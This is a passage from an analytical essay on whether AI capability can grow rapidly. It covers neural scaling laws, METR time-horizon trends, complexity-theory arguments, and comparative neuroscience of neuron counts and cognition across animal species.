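| Loss from limited data | 0.163 → 0.118 | 0.075 → 0.049 |
| Total | 1.94 → 1.86 | 1.97 → 1.92 |

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) made the correction in *Chinchilla Scaling*, after recovering 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart. They found that the formula fitted those points badly because Hoffmann's group had rounded the constants too heavily and their fitting program had stopped too early. The uncorrected formula implied that a model of this size needs about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected one implies about 20, the ratio that Hoffmann's group used. The correction did not change the central advice to increase parameters and data at the same rate, which *Evaluating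 the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed.

With either set of constants, ten times the computation reduces the loss by 3 or 4 per cent. If we subtract the irreducible part, the remainder falls by 29 per cent with the published constants and 34 per cent with the corrected ones. These falls correspond to exponents of about 0.15 and 0.18, close to the 1/6 that Liu and Gore derived theoretically. Halving the remainder takes about 100 times the computation with the published constants and about 50 times with the corrected ones.

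Scaling laws therefore show steeply diminishing returns, but in the form of a power law. If we measure capability by the inverse of the removable loss, capability grows by about a quarter each year when computation grows fourfold, which is exponential growth. Thorstad notes that scaling laws fall short of the proportionality that Chalmers needs, and on this measure they fall far short. However, this measure is unreliable because it depends on knowing E. The correction changed the estimate of E by 0.12, which is more than the improvement in loss from a tenfold increase in computation.

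None of this measures how much more a model can do when its loss falls from 1.97 to 1.92. Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens take no unusual skill to predict. The loss on a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose some skill, such as carrying digits in long addition, matters for only one token in 10,000. A model that acquires the skill might raise its probability for the right token from 1 per cent to 90 per cent. Its loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.00045. A fall of 0.05 could therefore include more than a hundred such skills.

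Small improvements also matter more in long tasks, where one mistake can spoil the result, as the earlier example of hourly success rates showed. A small fall in loss can therefore accompany many new abilities, but neither point shows that new abilities will appear, or which ones. Thorstad accepts that abilities sometimes emerge suddenly as models grow, and that one or more such leaps could in theory lead to superintelligence, but he argues that nobody has given a good reason to think this likely.

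### Problems that grow harder with size

Researchers observed scaling laws in particular networks, but Ramez Naam, a technologist and writer, has offered a more general reason to expect diminishing returns. It comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Naam argues that for many interesting problems, the work grows much faster than the size. He gives the example of computational chemistry, which remains difficult even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s.

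How much a more powerful computer can achieve depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. Suppose a computer can solve problems up to size 50, and its owner replaces it with one a thousand times as powerful.

| Work needed for size n | Largest problem before | Largest problem with 1,000 times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to n | 50 | 50,000 |
| Proportional to n² | 50 | 1,581 |
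| Proportional to n³ | 50 | 500 |
| Proportional to 2^n | 50 | 60 |

If we measure capability by the size of the largest solvable problem, the first three rows are power laws with exponents of 1, one-half and one-third, and the last row shows logarithmic returns. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, belongs in the last row if the method must guarantee the exact answer in every case.

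Naam applies the same reasoning to the design of minds. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only 1.41 times as intelligent as the team. The new AI would have about 70 per cent of its designer's intelligence, and each later AI would also be less intelligent than the one that designed it.

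In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern replies that the AI could simply copy itself to produce an equally intelligent successor. Gwern suggests a better reading of Naam's model, in which a fixed amount of computation produces a smaller improvement each time. An AI that can obtain more computation could then keep improving, though each step would require more computation than the last.

Gwern's broader reply is that every premise of the complexity argument is doubtful or false. The premises are that most useful tasks belong to the hard classes, that even the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, that slightly larger solutions bring only slightly larger rewards, and that small rewards have small long-term consequences.

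Problems are usually classified as hard based on the difficulty of finding exact answers in the worst case, but an agent often doesn't need an exact answer or face the worst case. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. They had also found exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities, because the cases that arise in practice are often easier than the worst ones. A similar shortcut works for protein folding, another of Naam's examples. A moderate-sized protein has perhaps 10^300 possible configurations, but DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 predicts its structure from learned patterns without searching through them all.

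Another way to deal with a hard problem is to change it into an easier one. A warehouse robot that sees poorly can follow lines painted on the floor, and a self-driving car can use laser sensors that would distract a human driver. Complexity theory also ignores constant factors. Two agents may face the same steep curve, but one that runs a thousand times faster can still solve problems that the other cannot. This advantage is small on an exponential curve, as the table shows, but considerable on the others.

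Gwern's remaining objections are that a tiny lead can win the whole prize in a competition, and that small leads add up. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. In 2016 the strongest chess program, Komodo, had an expected score of 94 per cent in a single game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating. If we treat that score as its chance of winning each game, Komodo would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time.

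The replies about approximation and changing the problem seriously weaken the complexity argument. They show that a problem's formal class is a poor guide to how capability grows with computation in practice, which has to be measured. The replies about competition and accumulation don't dispute how capability grows with computation. Gwern accepts that returns to computing resources diminish, but denies that the consequences are therefore small. That view is compatible with Thorstad's claim of sublinearity.

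### Task length, a measure that grows exponentially

Thorstad anticipates the objection that chess ratings and forecast errors are poor proxies for intelligence. He invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and says that nobody has yet. The most prominent candidate is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025, after Thorstad published his paper. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, mostly in software and research, then tests AI models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

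*Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision that METR (2026) published in January, puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon doubled on average every 196.5 days from 2019 onwards, every 130.8 days from 2023 and every 88.6 days from 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, or about a third of one doubling, which makes little difference to the trend.

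These figures are less exact than they look. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 between 170 and 729 minutes. Its suite contained 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

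METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend is therefore best established for work that a computer can check automatically, which is also the easiest work to train models on by trial and error.

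Naam doubts that the trend carries over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from inside AI companies to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of the research tasks that AI can complete, and that the overstatement is growing. Some of this data comes from *Research acceleration* (2026), in which OpenAI estimates from its own records that its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

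These figures support Naam's claims about how capable the agents are more clearly than those about how fast they are improving. In October the agents still failed more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, although METR had put the horizon of an older model at more than five hours. But they succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours in October than on tasks half as long in March. At that modest level of reliability, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's trend since 2019. Naam finds much slower growth at a success rate of 80 per cent, so an employer who needs reliable work may see less progress than one who can discard failures.

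With these qualifications, task length meets Thorstad's challenge, since it is a plausible measure that has grown exponentially for several years. But a measure can grow exponentially without being proportional to computing resources, so we need to compare their growth rates. When two quantities both grow exponentially, the elasticity of one with respect to the other is the ratio of the logarithms of their annual growth factors. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. If task length also grew fourfold a year, the elasticity would be 1.

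The table shows this comparison for METR's three periods. The last two columns use effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms. One assumes tenfold growth a year, the conservative estimate from Genewein et al. The other assumes 24-fold growth a year, which combines fourfold growth in computation with a higher estimate of algorithmic progress that they cite, sixfold a year.

| Period | Growth in task length per year | Elasticity if computation grows 4× | Elasticity if effective compute grows 10× | Elasticity if effective compute grows 24× |
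|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 3.6× | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| From 2023 | 6.9× | 1.40 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| From 2024 | 17.4× | 2.06 | 1.24 | 0.90 |

Task length has grown almost in proportion to training computation since 2019, and considerably faster than that since 2024. The middle column of the table divides one trend by the other, but this does not isolate the effect of using more computation, because over the same years developers also improved their architectures, data and training methods, and began to let models reason for longer before answering. The column therefore does not refute the claim that returns always diminish. When we adjust for better algorithms, most of the elasticities fall below 1, and with the higher estimate of algorithmic progress all of them do. The adjusted figures are rough, because researchers estimated algorithmic progress on other tasks, and it may have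 been faster or slower on METR's.

AI models can improve faster without faster growth in computation, as seems to have happened at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computation was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's own research, though it considered that share very uncertain.

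If that is right, an elasticity calculated by dividing the two trends would have nearly doubled at Anthropic without any change in what a given amount of extra computation achieves. Outsiders cannot fully check the finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers.

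To test this directly, researchers could train models with the same design and training method but several amounts of computation, as in the scaling-law experiments. They would then give each model the same time to work on METR's tasks and compare the lengths of the tasks the models could complete. The elasticity could be well below 1 even if task length kept doubling every few months, because better designs and training methods would account for the rest of the growth.

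## What comparisons between species show

Animals offer evidence on a much wider range of designs than AI models do. A honeybee has about a million neurons and an African elephant has 257 billion, and the ancestors of insects and mammals separated more than 500 million years ago. If capability depended only on neural resources, some measure of those resources would correctly rank all animals by capability. Animals with equal resources should differ in what they can do if architecture also matters. Biologists have tried four main measures of neural resources.

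### Four measures of neural resources

Brain mass is the simplest measure, and it ranks elephants and large whales above humans. It also ranks giraffes (about 700 grams) above gorillas (574 grams), according to figures compiled by Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*.

The encephalization quotient (EQ) corrects for body size, on the theory that a large body needs a large brain just to run it. In the standard version, which the psychologist Harry Jerison introduced in 1973, it is the animal's brain mass divided by the mass expected of a mammal its size:

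EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)), with both masses in grams

The expected brain mass for a 70-kilogram person is 204 grams, so a brain of 1,460 grams gives an EQ of about 7, the highest of any mammal. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) reports an EQ of 2.39 for the long-finned pilot whale.

EQ ranks humans first but ranks some other species wrongly. Capuchin monkeys have higher EQs than gorillas, but *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that gorillas have greater cognitive abilities. EQ also depends on the comparison group, since a human brain is seven times the size expected of a mammal but only three times that expected of a primate. And if an animal gains 30 per cent in weight, its EQ falls by 16 per cent, although its brain has not changed.

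The third measure is the total number of neurons. Most recent counts use a method called the isotropic fractionator. Researchers break up brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain, stir the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, stain those that belong to neurons and count a sample under a microscope. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues used this method and reported three times as many neurons in an elephant's brain as in a human's. However, 97.5 per cent of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The researchers suspect that many of these neurons control the trunk.

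The fourth measure, which Herculano-Houzel favours, counts only the neurons in the cerebral cortex or, in birds, the pallium, the corresponding part of the forebrain. The table gives counts for eight species. The bird counts come from *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz and colleagues, 2016).

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex or pallium |
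|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | – | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3,608 g | – | 37.2 billion (disputed) |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 57.5 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Honeybee | 0.001 g | just under 1 million | no cortex |

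Without the pilot whale, humans rank first and chimpanzees second in the last column. This is weaker support for the measure than it seems, because researchers already knew which species should come first and, with several measures to try, were likely to find one that put it there. Counting only cortical neurons also brings architecture into the measure, because it assumes that a neuron's contribution depends on its location in the brain.

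### The disputed whale counts

The pilot whale is a possible counterexample to the fourth measure. Mortensen's group took small samples of cortex from one hemisphere of each of ten whales, counted the neurons inside tiny frames, and multiplied the average density by the volume of the cortex. The ten estimates ranged from 29 to 46 billion neurons. The group concluded that the number of cortical neurons cannot explain why humans are cognitively superior to whales. An earlier study using a similar method estimated 12.8 billion for the minke whale.

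Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, including Herculano-Houzel, recounted the minke whale's cortical neurons with the isotropic fractionator. They processed the entire right half of one animal's brain and doubled the result, which gave 3.2 billion cortical neurons. That is a quarter of the earlier figure and close to the 2.9 billion they had predicted with a formula based on related land mammals. The same formula predicts about 3.5 billion for a pilot whale brain of average mass, less than a tenth of Mortensen's count.

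They blame the difference on undersampling. The earlier minke study counted at most 215 neurons per brain, and they estimate that its average frame contained less than one. But random error alone cannot explain a gap this large. Counting 200 neurons gives a random error of about 7 per cent, and Mortensen and colleagues, who counted an average of 198 per whale, estimated theirs at 8 per cent. If the new densities are right, the gap cannot be explained by samples that happened to come from crowded regions either. The densest block in the recounted minke whale had 4,510 neurons per milligram, whereas the earlier count implies an average of about 11,000. One of the two groups must have made a systematic error, perhaps in deciding which cells were neurons.

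Different counting methods can give similar results. In *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number in chimpanzee primary visual cortex*, frame counting gave 695 million neurons and the other two methods gave 658 million. The lower whale count is more plausible because it fits the pattern in related species, but it comes from a single animal, and a recount of the pilot whale itself would be more conclusive. The lower count has also persuaded some critics of Herculano-Houzel's measure. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025), Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues withdrew their argument that whales have more cortical neurons than humans without being more intelligent.

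### Why brains of equal mass have different numbers of neurons

Herculano-Houzel's scaling rules describe how the number of neurons rises with brain mass in each group of mammals. They are power laws, so each has a constant elasticity. The table shows what the rules for cortical neurons that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use predict for a tenfold increase in brain mass and for an imaginary animal with a brain as heavy as a human's.

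| Group | Elasticity | Cortical neurons when brain mass grows tenfold | Cortical neurons in a 1,460 g brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primates | 0.93 | 8.6 times as many | 24.5 billion |
| Elephants and their relatives | 0.65 | 4.5 times as many | 2.7 billion |
| Even-toed hoofed mammals and whales | 0.60 | 4.0 times as many | 2.0 billion |

Primates gain cortical neurons almost in proportion to brain mass, while rodents and the other groups gain them much more slowly. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), Herculano-Houzel calculated that a tenfold increase in neurons multiplies the mass of a rodent brain by about 35, but that of a primate brain by only about 11. A rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms.

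The difference comes from the size of the neurons. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, so each gram of cortex contains fewer of them. In primates, neurons stay nearly the same size as their number grows. Other brain cells, such as the glia that support neurons, have about the same density in all mammals. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014), by Herculano-Houzel and two colleagues, reports that the human brain has about the mass expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons. The formula in the table is less exact. It predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons for humans, but the count is 16.3 billion.

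Birds pack their neurons even more tightly. Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons in 28 species and found that parrot and songbird brains contain, on average, twice as many as primate brains of the same mass. A larger share of these neurons is also in the forebrain. According to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*, parrots have 1.6 pallial neurons for every neuron in the cerebellum, and songbirds have about one. Mammals have about one cortical neuron for every four in the cerebellum. Together, these differences give a macaw slightly more pallial neurons than a rhesus monkey has cortical ones, 1.9 billion against 1.7 billion, in a brain less than a quarter as heavy.

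Herculano-Houzel explains in Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016) that most neurons in birds stay small as brains grow and connect only to their neighbours, while a few grow large enough to make long connections. Anatomists used to think that neurons had to grow with the brain because they had to connect over longer distances. Keeping most neurons small saves mass and volume, which matter a great deal to a flying animal, but it does not necessarily save energy.

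Neurons differ, however, so equal numbers of them need not mean equal computing resources. Cortical neurons in the minke whale have shorter, less branched dendrites (the fibres that receive signals) than those in the giraffe, and fewer of the small spines on which many synapses form. The whale's neurons also contain a protein associated with producing heat, so they may use some of their energy to keep the brain warm. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues accept that three billion of these neurons may achieve less than three billion primate neurons.

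### Primates and the value of a large brain

To find out which measure best predicts capability, researchers need to test many species on the same tasks. *Overall Brain Size, and Not Encephalization Quotient, Best Predicts Cognitive Ability Across Non-Human Primates* (Robert Deaner and colleagues, 2007) compared several measures using general ability scores from an earlier analysis. That analysis had pooled published experiments on tasks such as finding hidden objects and learning that a rewarded choice had switched, and had estimated a score for each genus from how the experiments ranked the animals. Absolute brain size predicted these scores better than EQ did, and neocortex size predicted them no better than whole-brain size.

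For *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), Evan MacLean and colleagues gave 567 animals from 36 species one or both of two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then replaces the tube with a transparent one, and the animal has to go round to the end again instead of reaching straight for the food it can see. In the A-not-B task, the animal repeatedly finds food under one container, then watches the experimenter move the food to another and has to search there. Absolute brain size was again the best predictor of performance, and great apes did best. Relative brain size did not significantly predict performance across all the species, but it did among primates.

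These results seem to support brain mass, even though that measure fails badly with elephants and giraffes. The scaling rules explain why, because primates gain cortical neurons almost in proportion to brain mass, which makes mass a good substitute for neuron number within the group. Of MacLean's 36 species, 23 were primates and only seven were birds, in which the same brain mass contains many more neurons.

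### Ravens and parrots

*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) reports results on the cylinder task for five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws. Each bird had ten trials with the transparent tube. The table compares some of the birds' scores with those of MacLean's primates.

| Species | Brain volume | Neurons in the cortex or pallium | Correct trials |
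|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 368 cm³ | 6–7 billion | 100% |
| Raven | 14.5 cm³ | 1.2 billion | 100% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 cm³ | 0.5 billion | 97% |
| Gorilla | 490 cm³ | 8–9 billion | 94% |
| Rhesus monkey | 89 cm³ | 1.7 billion | 80% |

A chimpanzee's brain is about 25 times the size of a raven's but has only five or six times as many neurons in the relevant region. Neuron numbers therefore explain part of the birds' success, as Kabadayi's group suspected before the counts were available. They do not explain all of it, because jackdaws did better than rhesus monkeys despite having less than a third as many neurons.

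Parrots are a bigger problem for the neuron measure. In *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?*, parrots chose correctly in 45 per cent of cylinder task trials, while the three crow species averaged 96 per cent. Yet the two groups have similar brain sizes and neuron densities, and they often do equally well on harder tests. Either neuron number is a poor guide to self-control, or the cylinder task does not measure it well.

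There is good reason to doubt the tube task. An animal that has never encountered a transparent barrier may reach for the food because it doesn't know the barrier is there. Kabadayi's birds had grown up with transparent surfaces. Kabadayi and colleagues reanalysed MacLean's results for birds and found that four of the seven species improved over the ten trials, which suggests that these birds were still learning how the tube worked. The scoring also counted any contact with the front of the tube as a failure, even if the bird seemed to be exploring it. The A-not-B results are weaker still, because each animal had only one trial.

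Because chimpanzees and ravens both scored perfectly, the test also cannot show which species is better or how many neurons the task requires. A chimpanzee may use only a small part of its cortex to reach round a tube. The raven sample was also small. Five birds had ten trials each, and a species with a true success rate of 94 per cent would pass all 50 by luck about one time in twenty.

Wider test batteries avoid some of these problems. The Primate Cognition Test Battery covers physical tasks, such as tracking hidden objects and comparing quantities, and social ones, such as following a gaze. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports that hand-raised ravens performed much like chimpanzees and orangutans on an adapted version. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* reports that mouse lemurs did about as well as monkeys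 on a primate test, with brains one two-hundredth of the size. If animals with such different brains really perform similarly, either these abilities need far fewer neurons than apes and monkeys have, or the tests are too coarse to detect what the additional neurons do.

### What insects do with a million neurons

Insects provide the most extreme evidence that some abilities need few neurons. *Are Bigger Brains Better?* (2009), by Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven, reviewed experiments in which honeybees counted landmarks, sorted pictures into categories and learned the relations "same" and "different". In the best-known experiment, a bee saw a colour at the entrance to a maze and found sugar behind the matching colour inside. After learning this, it also tended to choose the matching pattern when the experimenters replaced the colours with black-and-white stripes. The bee had apparently learned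 a matching rule, not just which colour to approach.

Chittka and Niven argue that much of the difference between small and large brains comes from repeating similar circuits. A larger eye samples an image at more points, so the brain needs more copies of the circuit that processes each point. A larger body has more muscle to control. The extra neurons add detail and precision, but not necessarily new kinds of ability. They report that models of neural circuits suggest a few hundred neurons are enough for simple counting.

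Observers have recorded 59 distinct behaviours in the honeybee and 123 in the bottlenose dolphin, although the dolphin has many thousands of times as many neurons. By this measure, having many more neurons seems to add little capability. But the count depends on how finely observers divide behaviour, since "foraging" might count as one behaviour or as a dozen. Two species can also share a behaviour that one performs much more flexibly.

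The insect experiments give an upper limit on the number of neurons that particular abilities require. If a bee can match patterns, matching patterns takes fewer than a million neurons. The experiments are much weaker evidence about capability over a wide range of tasks. A brain large enough for any one of a hundred tasks may still be too small for all of them, just as a small neural network can learn any one of many tasks but not all at once. Bees also need many trials to learn the matching rule and still make frequent mistakes, so the comparison with vertebrates should include how quickly and reliably each animal learns.

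### Body size, ancestry and other confounders

A correlation between neuron number and test scores might come from something else that varies with both, most obviously body size. Caspar and colleagues calculate that body size explains 78 to 82 per cent of the variation in forebrain neuron number across mammals and about 90 per cent among primates. Even humans and ravens have about as many neurons as their body size predicts for their groups. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* reports that body size predicted cognitive ability better than brain size did in Deaner's data, though it also criticises those data as inaccurate and incomplete. Larger bodies are unlikely to make primates more intelligent. Brain size, body size and perhaps lifespan probably rise together, so the data cannot separate their effects.

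Larger primates may also find some tests easier because of their hands, eyesight or patience with experimenters. Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues (2016), in *Brain Size Predicts Problem-Solving Ability in Mammalian Carnivores*, gave a puzzle box to carnivores in zoos. Species with larger brains for their bodies opened it more often, and bears did best. Yet Herculano-Houzel's group found that the brown bear has only about a quarter of the cortical neurons expected for the mass of its cortex. Bears may likewise have succeeded because of strength, dexterity or persistence, or neuron number may matter less than her hypothesis implies.

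Shared ancestry also makes it easy to overcount the evidence. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans all have large brains and do well on the cylinder task, but they inherited much of both from a common ancestor, so they are not four independent cases. Statistical methods can correct for this if researchers know how the species are related, but according to Caspar and colleagues, only one study has combined such a correction with directly measured neuron counts. It found that birds with more forebrain neurons were more likely to invent new ways of feeding in the wild, but that both absolute and relative measures of the brain predicted this.

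In *Beyond Brain Size* (2018), Corina Logan and colleagues make a more basic objection. A brain has many parts with different functions, and evolution can enlarge them separately, so total size combines changes with different causes and effects. They recommend studying particular brain regions and behaviours in closely related species. In *The Relationship between Cognition and Brain Size or Neuron Number*, Andrew Barron and Faelan Mourmourakis make a similar case against neuron number. They observe that the correlations weaken as researchers include more distantly related groups, as one would expect if architecture differs between groups. For example, adding neurons as a new layer of processing may have different effects from adding them to an existing layer.

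The dispute continued in 2025, when a group led by Jensen defended the number of forebrain neurons as the best available brain-based predictor of cognition in birds and mammals. Caspar and colleagues replied that none of the 16 articles Jensen's group cited for this had used neuron counts directly. They also criticised how Barron and Mourmourakis had estimated many of their neuron counts. However, Caspar's group accept that neuron numbers matter as one factor among many, and Jensen's group agree that the counts are too imprecise a guide to infer how dinosaurs behaved.

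### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Selection experiments can avoid many of these problems because they change brain size within a single species. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs and Benefits of Evolving a Larger Brain* (2013), Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies. After two generations, the brains of the two groups differed by about 9 per cent. The researchers then tested whether the fish could learn to tell two symbols from four to find food. Large-brained females did better than small-brained females, but the two groups of males did not differ.

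Large-brained male guppies had guts about 20 per cent smaller than those of small-brained males, and in females the difference was about 8 per cent. Large-brained fish also produced about 19 per cent fewer offspring in their first brood. These results support the idea that brain tissue competes with other organs for energy. They also show why evolution need not favour the most capable brain, since a guppy that learns faster may leave fewer descendants.

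*Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number of neurons* later found that the large-brained fish had more neurons at similar densities. The selection experiment therefore comes close to adding neurons while keeping the architecture fixed, and it is the best causal evidence that more neurons can improve learning. This evidence is not conclusive, because breeding for brain size may also have changed wiring, body chemistry or motivation. For example, a fish with a smaller gut might work harder for food.

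Zegni Triki and colleagues (2023) then bred guppies for a larger telencephalon (the front part of the brain) relative to the rest of the brain. In *Experimental Expansion of Relative Telencephalon Size Improves the Main Executive Function Abilities in Guppy*, they report that these fish did better on tests of self-control, memory and adapting to a changed rule. This supports the view that where neurons are added matters as well as how many.

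Evidence from natural variation within other species is mixed. Caspar and colleagues cite a study of laboratory mice that found no link between neuron number and performance, and research on people that found a moderate link, with marked differences between the sexes. *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes three studies in which the number of cortical neurons varied by 100 per cent or more between people. If those differences are not counting errors, many people function normally with half as many cortical neurons as others.

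### Experiments that could separate resources from architecture

The most informative comparison would measure a curve for each group of animals instead of a single score for each species. Researchers could test several species of crow, parrot and monkey with different numbers of neurons on a task that gets steadily harder, such as remembering where food is after increasing delays. For each group, they would plot the longest delay at which each species still succeeded three times out of four against its number of forebrain neurons. Measuring the longest delay would avoid the perfect scores seen in the cylinder task.

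If resources were all that mattered, the three curves would coincide. If crows needed half as many neurons as monkeys at every delay, architecture would change the number of neurons needed by a constant factor. If the crows' advantage grew with the delay, it would resemble the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs, which grew with scale. None of these conclusions depends on how we convert delays into amounts of intelligence. However, the task would have to suit each animal's body and senses, and we would need to confirm the result on other tasks.

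Animals with unusually many or few neurons for their brain size would help to separate the effects of neuron number and brain mass. The raccoon has twice as many neurons as expected for the size of its brain, and the brown bear has far fewer than expected in its cortex. If neuron number matters more than mass, raccoons should do better than other carnivores with brains of the same size, and bears worse, on tasks that need neither strength nor dexterity.

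Kotrschal bred guppies for larger brains and tested how well they learned. Researchers could also do the reverse, breeding guppies for fast learning and then counting their neurons. A large increase in neuron number would suggest that resources had been limiting the fish. Faster learning without additional neurons would point to changes in wiring or in how synapses adjust. Replicate lines would show whether the same changes evolve each time, and measuring gut size and number of offspring would show whether a better architecture reduces them less than a larger brain does.

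## Small differences in brains, large differences in ability

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived seven or eight million years ago. The human brain is three to four times the size of the chimpanzee's (van den Heuvel, Ardesch and colleagues, 2023, *Human and chimpanzee shared and divergent neurobiological systems*), but of the two species, only humans do algebra and have landed on the Moon. People's brains differ far less from one another, yet some people make discoveries in physics that others cannot follow. If capability rose as slowly with resources as neural scaling laws suggest, neither gap in ability should be so wide. Either extra brain tissue adds more capability than those laws imply, or something other than the amount of tissue causes most of the difference.

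### What the growth of the human brain implies

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues from human evolution that steady gains in cognition do not always require exponential growth in hardware. He is replying to people who doubt that machines could far surpass humans, who sometimes argue that such growth is always necessary. *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's. Over roughly five million years, brains in the human lineage grew about fourfold and did not have to grow a hundredfold, because natural selection also improved their algorithms, the procedures that neural circuits carry out.

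He thinks that most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are almost certainly algorithmic, rather than the result of a fourfold enlargement alone. He reasons that strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to produce a human, it should have taken much less time. Kotrschal's guppies support the premise about speed, since their brain sizes diverged within two generations, but the experiment also revealed drawbacks of a larger brain. Hominid brains may have grown slowly because brain tissue needs a lot of energy, and not because larger brains were useless without new algorithms.

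The argument is also compatible with logarithmic returns for a fixed design. If capability is the logarithm of brain size, a fourfold enlargement adds 0.6 times as much capability as a tenfold one. Nobody has a scale that can show the gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger than that, and better algorithms could account for any remainder. Human evolution refutes the narrower claim that large cognitive gains need an enormous increase in hardware even when the algorithms also improve. Yudkowsky was arguing against that claim, but someone can believe in logarithmic returns for a given architecture without accepting it.

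Yudkowsky also infers from the growth of brains that better thinking kept bringing large benefits. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If an extra unit of energy did more for survival and reproduction in the immune system than in the brain, selection would shift energy to the immune system until the returns were equal. A mutation might then let the brain do the same work with 19 per cent. If the animal gains little from thinking better, because it can already outwit the deer it hunts, its descendants should evolve smaller brains and use the saved energy elsewhere. If better thinking still brings large benefits, their brains should grow, because each unit of tissue now achieves more.

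Economists call this kind of growth the Jevons paradox. More efficient lamps make light cheaper, and people may then use so much more light that they consume more electricity than before. Yudkowsky infers from the growth of hominid brains that better algorithms raised the return on brain tissue, and that neither the benefits of cognition nor the cognitive benefits of extra neurons were diminishing sharply.

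In a simple model, a brain with B units of tissue and algorithms of efficiency A does the work of A × B units of ordinary tissue. If the tissue reduces reproductive success in proportion to B, and the work it does raises reproductive success by (A × B)^e, with e between 0 and 1, then the brain size with the greatest net benefit is proportional to A^(e/(1−e)). The table also covers a benefit that grows logarithmically and one that stops growing after a fixed amount of mental work.

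| Benefit of effective tissue | Best brain size when algorithms become twice as efficient | Efficiency gain needed for a fourfold larger brain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of work | Half as large | None is enough |
| Logarithmic | Unchanged | None is enough |
| Power law, e = 0.2 | 1.2 times as large | 256 times |
| Power law, e = 0.5 | 2 times as large | 4 times |
| Power law, e = 0.8 | 16 times as large | 1.4 times |

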